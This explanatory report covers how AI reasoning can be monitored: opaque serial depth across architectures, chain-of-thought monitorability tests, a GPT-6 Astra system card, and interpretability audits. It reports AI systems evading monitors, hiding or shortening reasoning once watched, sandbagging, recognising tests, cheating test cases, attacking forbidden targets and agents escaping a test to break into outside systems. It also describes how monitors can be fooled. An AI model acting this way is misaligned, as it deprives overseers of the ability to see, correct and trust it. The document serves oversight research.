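Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, is more ambiguous. Many of its layers keep a running summary of the text, like recurrent blocks, so one might expect its depth to grow with every token. But each update has a simple form. It multiplies the old summary s by something and adds something else, and neither of these depends on s. In that case two updates collapse into one of the same kind:

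a₂ × (a₁ × s + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁) × s + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A computer can therefore combine the updates in pairs, so 1,024 updates take ten rounds instead of 1,024. The real model uses tables of numbers in place of a and b, which adds some depth to each round. Kimi-K3 is moderately deeper than an ordinary transformer of its size. Sheffield and colleagues consider it somewhat more worrying for that reason, but probably less so than if it had reached the same depth by stacking layers.

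### Depth that understates it

A group of models can hide a great deal of computation without much depth. Agents that exchange only ordinary text leave NLS depth unchanged, however many there are, but agents could also pass activations directly to each other. If 1,000 copies of the 60-layer model each do one pass and send their activations to one more copy, the longest unread path is two passes, a depth of 10,320, but the amount of unread computation grows about a thousandfold.

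For such cases, Sheffield and colleagues propose also tracking the total computation in any set of models that communicate without readable text. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls on companies to report depth. It similarly warns that agents might share parts of their stored attention data with very little effect on the reported depth.

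Training can also make a chain of thought unreadable without changing the NLS depth. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 differ greatly in legibility but have the same depth because they share an architecture. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately defined depth this way so that developers could calculate it before training. A low depth therefore shows only that long reasoning has to pass through tokens that began as human language, not that people can still understand them.

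Developers can also train a model to do several steps of its written reasoning in one pass, which shortens the text without changing the depth. A shallow model trained on a much deeper model's text might pick up hidden ways of using words that it would not have developed on its own, so Sheffield and colleagues want developers to disclose such training.

Depth limits what a model can do in one pass, and better models come closer to that limit. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI research in which some architecture changes helped models reason without a chain of thought, but so did making the base model better at predicting text. Two models of equal depth can therefore differ in how much reasoning they can do without a chain of thought, and a newer model may well do more.

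### Who decides what people can read

All of these figures depend on which steps someone decides are readable. For DiffusionGemma, that decision changes the result by a factor of about 26.

DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens. Each block starts as random tokens, which the model revises for up to 48 rounds. After each round, it passes on the current draft, which people can read, and a list of numbers for every position. Each list is an average of the numbers that represent the possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. If the model assigns 60% to "cat" and 40% to "dog", the list is a 60/40 mix of the numbers for the two words.

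Engels and colleagues used Google DeepMind's calculator to find the depth with and without readable blends. If the blends are unreadable, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model on which DiffusionGemma is based. If they are readable, it is 23,571, only 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The higher figure assumes the model runs all 48 rounds, but it usually stops after 12 to 16, so its depth in normal use would be about a third of that figure.

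To find out which figure was fairer, the researchers removed most of the information from the blends. At each position, they kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%. In both cases the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it needs little from the blend beyond a short list of tokens.

Engels and colleagues then used 800 prompts from real users to check what those tokens were. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of the tokens, even in the earliest rounds, matched the final token at that position or a nearby one, or were close to it in meaning. With the eight-token rule, many of the tokens in later rounds did none of these. They were probably noise, since the model's output was nearly settled by then, but the researchers could not rule out that some carried hidden reasoning.

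This is good evidence that people can read most of what DiffusionGemma passes between rounds, but its reasoning is harder to follow. When the model was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told to answer before explaining, it first wrote 9. It then filled in the reasoning further down and went back to change the answer to 8. An ordinary transformer could not have done this, because it cannot revise a word it has already written.

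In another test, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers and replace a final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers and only then replaced it. Someone who saw only the finished text would have missed a step that the answer depended on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out more generally that a readable snapshot of a calculation does not explain it. If one draft says "the answer is 8" and the next says "the answer is 7", a reader can see that the answer changed but not why.

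The tests that found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 could also have missed reasoning hidden within a single block, because the model's answers ran over many blocks. It writes those blocks in order, much as an ordinary transformer writes words.

Sheffield and colleagues know of these experiments but still count DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because they expect this kind of inspection to work less well on larger models and because the blends have no clear counterpart in the human-made material that models learn from. A governing body that allowed up to twice the depth of an ordinary model would therefore approve DiffusionGemma if it accepted Brown-Cohen and colleagues' view and refuse it if it accepted Sheffield and colleagues'. The two groups also disagree about methods that let an ordinary language model reason with blends of words. Unlike Sheffield and colleagues,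 Brown-Cohen and colleagues would treat these blends as readable, partly because such models seem in practice to follow only a few lines of reasoning at a time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to settle such questions. A reviewer could test whether people can use the step to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or could consider what training rewarded the step for. They also describe a check in which researchers reword a chain of thought without changing its meaning. If the model then does much worse, it may have been relying on something that people cannot see in the words. But these tests require a trained model, and the main advantage of depth was that a reviewer could assess it before training.

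A more mechanical rule, such as counting any step as readable if only a small amount of information passes through it, would avoid some of the judgement. Sheffield and colleagues found that this rule would accept abstract chains of thought, whose tokens mean nothing to people, and reject diffusion models that pass on only ordinary words. They also considered requiring the chain of thought to stay legible. That would give developers a reason to train models to write clean English, which might make the text a less accurate record of the reasoning.

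Their own rule seems the best of these for a decision before training, because a developer can apply it to a design and a training plan. It tends to refuse models like DiffusionGemma, whose hidden numbers turned out to be mostly legible. A governing body could avoid some of these refusals by letting a developer train a small version and repeat Engels and colleagues' experiments on it. The body would have to decide in advance which results would be enough, since the developer will prefer the interpretation that makes its model look shallow.

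## Testing whether a trained model's reasoning can be monitored

Opaque serial depth limits how much reasoning a design can hide. Once the developer has trained the model, a reviewer can also test how much its chain of thought reveals in practice. In most of these tests, the model does a task, then a monitor reads what the model wrote and answers a question about what the model did. The testers know the right answer, so they can score the monitor. The monitor is usually another language model, because people couldn't read all the text that a widely used model produces.

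Developers already depend on this kind of monitoring. According to Hashim, OpenAI has said reading chains of thought helped it catch misbehaviour while training a model. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hashim reports that many people think better monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have let OpenAI stop them much sooner.

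### Why monitorability is fragile

Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why a model might reveal its intentions in its chain of thought. On a hard task, the model may have to write its reasoning down, while on an easier one it may do so only out of habit from training. Researchers had already caught models planning misbehavior in their chains of thought, but Korbak and colleagues could not tell how much each reason contributed to this, as Crouse noted in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (2025).

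A model that reasons in readable text only out of habit can lose that habit with further training. When reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, the reasoning can drift away from readable English, as it did in DeepSeek's R1-Zero. If developers instead reward chains of thought that look harmless, the model could learn to leave out the incriminating parts and behave just as badly. Even rewarding a pleasant final answer could affect the reasoning. New architectures that allow long latent reasoning could also remove the model's need to write its reasoning out.

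Korbak and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, therefore asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when choosing an architecture or deciding whether to release a model. Nothing obliges developers to do this, and each company can decide how much loss of monitorability to accept.

### How the tests work

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* introduced 13 evaluations that run in 24 environments. They are of three types:

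- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask about something that testers can check in the result, such as whether the model wrote code that cheats its tests.

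A hint makes a simple intervention test. Suppose testers give a model 300 multiple-choice science questions, each with a note that names one option as the answer. By also running the questions without the notes, they work out that the notes changed 200 answers and made no difference to the other 100. The monitor then reads each chain of thought and judges whether the note influenced the answer. Say it recognises 160 of the 200 influenced answers (a true positive rate of 0.8) and correctly clears 90 of the other 100 (a true negative rate of 0.9). OpenAI's score, g-mean², multiplies the two rates:

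g-mean² = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

A monitor that called every answer influenced would have a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so it would score 0. Tossing a coin would score 0.25.

Models sometimes change their answers by chance, which can make an intervention look effective when it is not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, omits an intervention test's result if fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect.

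OpenAI found in 2025 that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. Monitoring a model's chain of thought worked much better than monitoring its actions and final answers alone, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly while being easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. A governing body could therefore ask an applicant why a smaller, slower model would not be enough.

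The score also depends on the monitor, which may be too weak to notice clear evidence or so sensitive that it flags harmless text. If the monitor misjudges one model, the other can appear better, so a regulator comparing two models would need to use the same monitor for both and review some of its mistakes.

### Taking the chain of thought away

A high monitorability score doesn't show whether the model needed to write down its reasoning. Researchers can test this by preventing it from writing any and seeing which tasks it can still do. If it fails at a task, it probably needs the chain of thought for tasks of that difficulty, so a monitor will have something to read. If it succeeds, it doesn't need to write out its reasoning on such tasks, even if it usually does.

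The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, expresses the result as a time horizon. A model with a ten-minute horizon can solve about half of the mathematics competition problems that take people ten minutes, without writing out its reasoning. Depth does not measure how well a model can solve problems this way.

A model's skill at mathematics is only a rough guide to whether it could plan sabotage in one pass. Redwood Research would prefer to test the abilities that matter most for safety, such as undermining oversight or exchanging unreadable messages with other agents. It also recommends giving the model some practice at answering without a chain of thought, since it may otherwise perform below its ability.

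OpenAI separately measures controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought. The tests pair problems from existing benchmarks with instructions such as to write only in lowercase or avoid certain words. A low score is reassuring, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either. A high score shows only that the model might be able to disguise its reasoning. Long chains of thought are harder to control, so OpenAI compares chains of similar length.

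### The report about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, also called looping. It cited an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming harder but said this was "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" (Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops. Raschka thinks it probably does, but points out that additional ordinary layers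 would also fit Pachocki's figure.

If the figure is right, Astra is far from a design that takes thousands of latent steps without writing any text. But outsiders cannot check it, because OpenAI has not said how many layers GPT-4 had.

Pachocki also did not specify whether he was counting the path for one token or for a whole answer. The two would differ greatly if Astra's loops shared their stored results. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that hidden reasoning could then continue from token to token while the written tokens were only filler. Pachocki's statement does not rule this out, but it is not evidence that Astra works this way.

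### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI published the system card two days later. It compares Astra mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. It reports that Astra was better aligned, meaning it more often behaved as OpenAI intended, but was harder to monitor.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a forbidden target planted in a hard security task | 55.4% | 0% |
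| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Signs in the chain of thought, on those coding tasks, that the model suspected a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Followed instructions about its chain of thought (750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Time horizon without a chain of thought | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The rise in controllability from 16.1% to 60.9% applies only to chains of thought of that length. GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, scored 1.7%. AISI got higher figures for both models in its own test, 93% for Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it too found that control weakened as the reasoning got longer.

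Two of OpenAI's examples show why controllability scores should be interpreted carefully. In the first, the model had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. Astra did so and still set out the whole calculation, so a monitor could have followed it. In the second, the model had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly. That chain of thought was useless to a monitor, but the question only required recalling a fact. A model's control over its chain of thought is most worrying when the model can also do the task without writing out its reasoning.

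In the ordinary monitorability tests, a monitor given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often omitted or understated the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

However, the gap remained in a test of destructive actions and in one set of health questions, even when Astra wrote at length. The testers' intervention shifted its answers, but the reason in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the intervention. A longer chain of thought would not help a reviewer in such cases, because the text looks complete.

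A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the improvement was real, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But in one test Astra scored better because it hid its misconduct less skilfully, and in two others because the monitor had made mistakes about Sol. A monitor that saw everything, which is what OpenAI uses in practice, generally did worse on Astra.

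AISI also found that people could usually understand Astra's reasoning, but it was more compressed than in earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Outside customers normally see summaries instead of the reasoning itself. During AISI's long cybersecurity tests, up to 80% of those summaries were missing, so a monitor that relied on them would often have had no summary to check.

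### When the model has a reason to hide

OpenAI also tested what happens when a model tries to avoid detection. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought, but specialised monitors that also saw Astra's actions caught nearly all of the sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of these results come from tests where researchers told the model to evade the monitor, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do.

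Deliberate underperformance was harder to catch, because a wrong answer looks much the same whether or not the model could have done better. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance by Astra. This is a serious problem for any approval regime that relies on tests of dangerous abilities, since a model could pass by doing badly on purpose.

In one evaluation, Astra wrote much less after merely learning that a monitor would read its chain of thought. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a model writes the same way in a test as it does in deployment. OpenAI found that instructions could make Astra less monitorable but not more, which slightly eases the concern that test scores are inflated. But a model could still write normally during a review and reveal less afterwards.

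OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. When a secret task needed written reasoning, a monitor with access to everything always detected the task. The company infers that the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks this goes too far. In *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), he argues that a model could write down the innocent-looking parts of a plan and do only the incriminating part in a single pass, much as a revolutionary who knows the secret police will read his notebook can still use it for train times. Such a plan could be longer than any the model could manage without writing, so the time horizon may understate the danger.

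### How far the alignment scores can compensate

OpenAI said it released Astra despite the fall in monitorability because the model was better aligned. A governing body might accept such a trade if the evidence for better alignment did not depend on the chain of thought, but some of it does.

In the simulated coding tasks, for example, OpenAI took past tasks from its own staff, had each model produce the next turn and used a monitor to check the chain of thought for misbehaviour. A model that wrote less about its intentions could therefore receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Mowshowitz makes this objection to several of the card's results, although he accepts that it does not apply to tests of what the model did. The test in which Astra refused to attack the planted target is one of these.

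A model might also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. When OpenAI excluded the coding tasks on which either model had written that it suspected a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining tasks could still include some where a model suspected a test but didn't write it down, and Astra writes down less than its predecessor.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found written signs of suspicion in 50.6% of its samples when Astra reasoned at its highest setting. Apollo also had only three days for testing. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

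AISI's results were less favourable. It gave Astra very difficult simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they clearly prohibited using it. Astra often considered that the situation might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell how much this affected its behaviour.

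### Architecture or capability

OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper and now works at OpenAI, attributed the whole fall in monitorability to "a jump in intelligence", but the card says that OpenAI is still investigating the cause. The card's statement about architecture also covers only controllability, and looping would be more likely to affect how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

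A more capable model may well write less reasoning because it makes fewer false starts. Raschka compares it to a good student, who needs less scrap paper in an exam for the same reason. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable as a result. Capability is therefore a plausible cause of shorter reasoning, but shorter reasoning could still be harder to monitor. OpenAI's tests in 2025 found that a smaller model with longer reasoning is easier to monitor than a larger model with shorter reasoning.

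Mowshowitz accepts that capability explains much of the decline but doubts it explains all of it. Given Astra's general ability, he would have expected a time horizon of five to nine minutes without a chain of thought, but AISI measured 30.9 minutes. His estimate is informal, and AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. He also points out that Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning, whereas earlier OpenAI research found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability. He suggests that the training data may now contain many accounts of AI companies reading chains of thought.

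Controllability rose during training. If the architecture stayed the same throughout that stage, something in the training must have contributed to the rise, though a looped model might still learn such control more easily than an ordinary one.

OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Sol provides another partial comparison. The company trained it with the same types of data and methods as Astra, but it performs about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity tests. It followed instructions about its chain of thought in 23.2% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. This fits the view that Astra's rate is higher because Astra is more capable. It would fit the architectural explanation equally well if Astra loops and GPT-6 Sol does not, and the card does not describe either design.

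The cleanest experiment would be to train two models, one looped and one not, on the same data in the same way until they were equally capable. If the looped model could do more without writing out its reasoning, the architecture would be the likely cause. Comparing it with an ordinary model of the same depth would then show whether looping did anything that extra layers would not. Existing research has not gone this far. Raschka describes an experiment on the full-bandwidth transformer, which feeds activations back along with each token. The feedback shortened the written reasoning at first, but the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. They did not compare it with a larger ordinary model.

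Training two leading models just to compare them would be very expensive. Redwood Research proposes a cheaper method, which compares a new model's gain in ability without a chain of thought with its gain in overall ability. Suppose that in past models, each 10-point gain in overall ability came with a 5-point gain without a chain of thought. If a new model gained 10 points overall and 15 without a chain of thought, general progress would account for only 5 of those 15. The other 10 would need another explanation, such as the new architecture, the training or leaked test questions.

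Redwood wants companies to test how far prompting and further training can make models of different designs hide their reasoning. Outside experts would see the full results and run their own experiments. The reviews would happen regularly, perhaps every six months, and cover powerful models that a company uses only internally.

The answer would determine which rules could help. If looping caused most of the loss in monitorability, a governing body could refuse looped designs or limit their depth. If capability caused it, ordinary transformers would also become harder to monitor as they improved, and a rule about architecture would only slow the decline. The body would then have to test each trained model and be prepared to refuse the most capable ones.

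### An undefined limit

OpenAI wrote in the card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The card does not define the limit or give a score or test for it. OpenAI says only that it plans to share more about its approach in the coming months.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, although monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage. Without a published limit, outsiders cannot tell whether the model came close to it.

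A usable limit would have to specify the tasks, the monitor, what the monitor can see and the length of the reasoning, because those choices could decide whether a model passes. If a governing body had set the pass mark at GPT-5.6 Sol's average score, Astra would have passed with a monitor that saw only its actions and failed at most reasoning lengths with one that saw only its chain of thought. The body would also need a separate limit on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, because a model that reasons openly in every test may still be able to do the same work without writing it out.

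## Inspecting a model's internal activity

Reasoning that a model does not write down still passes through its activations. Mechanistic interpretability research explains a trained model's behaviour from its activations and weights. If the explanations were reliable enough, a governing body could approve a model whose chain of thought revealed little, because reviewers would have another way to find out what it was doing.

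### Three tools for reading activations

The simplest tool is a probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with an imaginary model that has only three neurons, the units whose values make up the activations. A researcher gives the model many texts about cats and averages the activations, which come to [0.8, 0, 0.35]. To check a new text, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching average and adds the results. A text with activations of [0.7, 0.1, 0.4] scores 0.70 and is probably about cats, while one with [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores 0.08 and probably isn't. Researchers usually fit the numbers to examples with and without the property being tested, so that the scores separate the two groups as well as possible.

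A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. Training a probe also requires someone to decide what to look for and collect labelled examples, which is easy for a concept like cats but hard for a secret intention to deceive the developer.

A sparse autoencoder can find properties that nobody chose in advance. It is a small network that converts the activations x into a much longer list of numbers f, then rebuilds the activations from that list as x̂. Training minimises

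‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

None of the numbers in f can be negative, and λ sets how heavily training penalises large ones. As a result, most of the numbers are zero for any given token. Researchers call each entry in f a feature, and name it by looking at the texts that give it the highest values.

The names researchers give to a model's internal features can mislead. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and different teams mapping the same model got different results. A reviewer can safely report that a feature was active, but saying what it means requires further evidence, such as an experiment in which researchers change the feature and observe what the model does.

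A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic builds one from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a short written explanation. The other sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards explanations that make the rebuilt activation accurate, which the researchers measure as

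FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't require explanations to be true. When researchers compared explanations with the text the model had been reading, claims about its general topic were right about 64% of the time and specific quotes or numbers only 24%, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Researchers can't check claims about the model's reasoning against the text, but they can sometimes test them by experiment. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, turned it back into an activation and pushed the model's internal activity in that direction. The rhyme changed to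 "mouse" or "house" about half the time. An NLA is therefore best used to suggest what to investigate, and researchers have to confirm its explanations with other methods.

### Looking for a planted property

Researchers can test such tools by planting a property in a model and asking investigators who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It then trained the model to exploit most of those biases and conceal that it was doing so. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Investigators who noticed the model adding chocolate to recipes still had to work out why it did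 so.

Anthropic later gave the task to AI agents. Its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA, but without the model's training data, found the underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other tools for inspecting the model's internals. The improvement is large, but a reviewer who relied on this method would still miss the motive in at least 85% of attempts.

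The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. The output of an NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model included individual biases but not the motive behind them. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help. A regulator might therefore learn more from training data than from activations, at least when particular documents caused the problem.

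For AuditBench, a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. The behaviours included constant flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and one correct guess counted as success.

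With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts, such as half-finished texts for the target to complete, without looking inside the target model.

Tools that work on a model's internal activity did worse. On the easiest group of models to audit, five of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One of them, with an overall success rate of 22.3%, pushed the model's activations towards honesty, but the model often admitted to faults it did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

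Some failures came from the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a fairly small model. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have used the clue. On the other hand, planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop by themselves, because the training that plants them changes only a small part of what the model represents.

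Internal access may matter more when a model's behaviour shows no sign of a problem. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game, in which investigators without internal access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. OpenAI said it probably could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance in GPT-6 Astra.

### What a clean result is worth

All 56 models in AuditBench had something for investigators to find, so the success rates do not measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model. A governing body would need to know that rate before refusing a model because of an audit.

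It would also need to know how much reassurance to take from an audit that found nothing. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. The audit would find such a behaviour 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the behaviour is there falls to

(0.2 × 0.42) / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) = 9.5%

On the hardest models in AuditBench, the investigator's average success rate was 22.2%. At that rate, the chance would fall only from 20% to about 16%.

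Better tools would improve these figures, but showing that a model contains nothing dangerous would still be harder than searching for one known type of behaviour. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* questions whether anyone can credibly claim a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. Reviewers can show that a mechanism exists by finding it once, but to show that none exists, they would have to account for everything in the model that could matter. An NLA with a score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation in one layer's activations unexplained. Sparse autoencoders also miss some concepts, in ways that are hard to predict.

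### Unspoken awareness of tests

Reviewers can still get useful evidence from these tools without a complete account of the model. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations kept referring to the user's supposed native language, long before the model replied. Researchers then looked for a cause and found faulty training examples in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

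In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. A separate method that traces the influence of individual features supported this.

The findings about test awareness matter most for approval, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured test awareness in Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each token, and flagged the response if any explanation referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

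The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) of ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. A rate just above 5% is therefore weak evidence. But the rate was 16% in a test of destructive actions and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with under 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model represented a situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether the measured rate fell when they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic. It fell or stayed the same in all of them. However, in a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because only 50 tokens were sampled from a response several thousand tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend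 using the measure only to compare tests or conditions. A regulator could compare a developer's safety tests this way and give less weight to good behaviour on those the model most often seemed to recognise as tests.

### Finding an error without being able to fix it

A developer might argue that tools for inspecting a model's internal activity make it safer because engineers can use them to correct its mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical triage, using 400 short patient cases. Doctors had judged 144 of them hazardous, for example because of a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, recognised 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). Yet a probe trained on the model's activations, given one hazardous and one harmless case, would score the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time.

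The 98.2% figure may overstate how much information about the hazards the model's activations contained. Of the 400 cases, a doctor invented 200, and 132 of these were hazardous. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 were hazardous. A probe that only distinguished invented cases from real ones would score about 83% on the same measure. Since 98.2% is well above that, the activations probably did contain a good deal of information about the hazards themselves.

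The researchers then tried four ways of using internal information to correct the missed hazards. One used Steerling-8B, the language model built around named concepts, and the others used Qwen.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising hazard-related features from a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
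| Adding a correction to the activations at layer 22 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Adding a much stronger correction at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the concepts did more harm than good, and changing random concepts had a similar effect. The sparse autoencoder's failure is less informative because no ready-made one existed for this model. The researchers trained their own on only the 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active for each token, which is not very sparse. For the corrections in the last two rows, they took the difference between the model's average activations on detected and missed hazards and added it while the model ran. The best result would raise the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 (56%).

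Basu and colleagues conclude that regulators should not assume that understanding a model's internals will let people correct it. Their results are good evidence against a developer's promise to repair faults this way after release, but are less of a problem for a reviewer who only wants to detect faults. A hospital could leave Qwen unchanged and use the probe as a separate alarm, although doctors would first have to label enough cases to train the probe, and it might miss kinds of hazard absent from those cases.

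### A supporting role

Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full account of how neural networks compute their outputs. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026), it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate real incidents, such as attacks by its models on outside computer systems.

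Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025). Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. A governing body that accepted internal evidence in place of a readable chain of thought would be relying on these tools more than their developers do.

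Some researchers are more optimistic about a full account. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in large language models have one main job after all. A preliminary check of one open model put the share at roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz considers the result important but does not think it means interpretability will soon be solved. A reviewer who knew every neuron's main job would still have to work out what the neurons do together.

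### When the architecture is new

Researchers usually have to fit these tools to a particular model, and often to a particular layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA transferred well between versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully. A new architecture is a much bigger change, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* criticises many studies for not checking whether their methods work across architectures.

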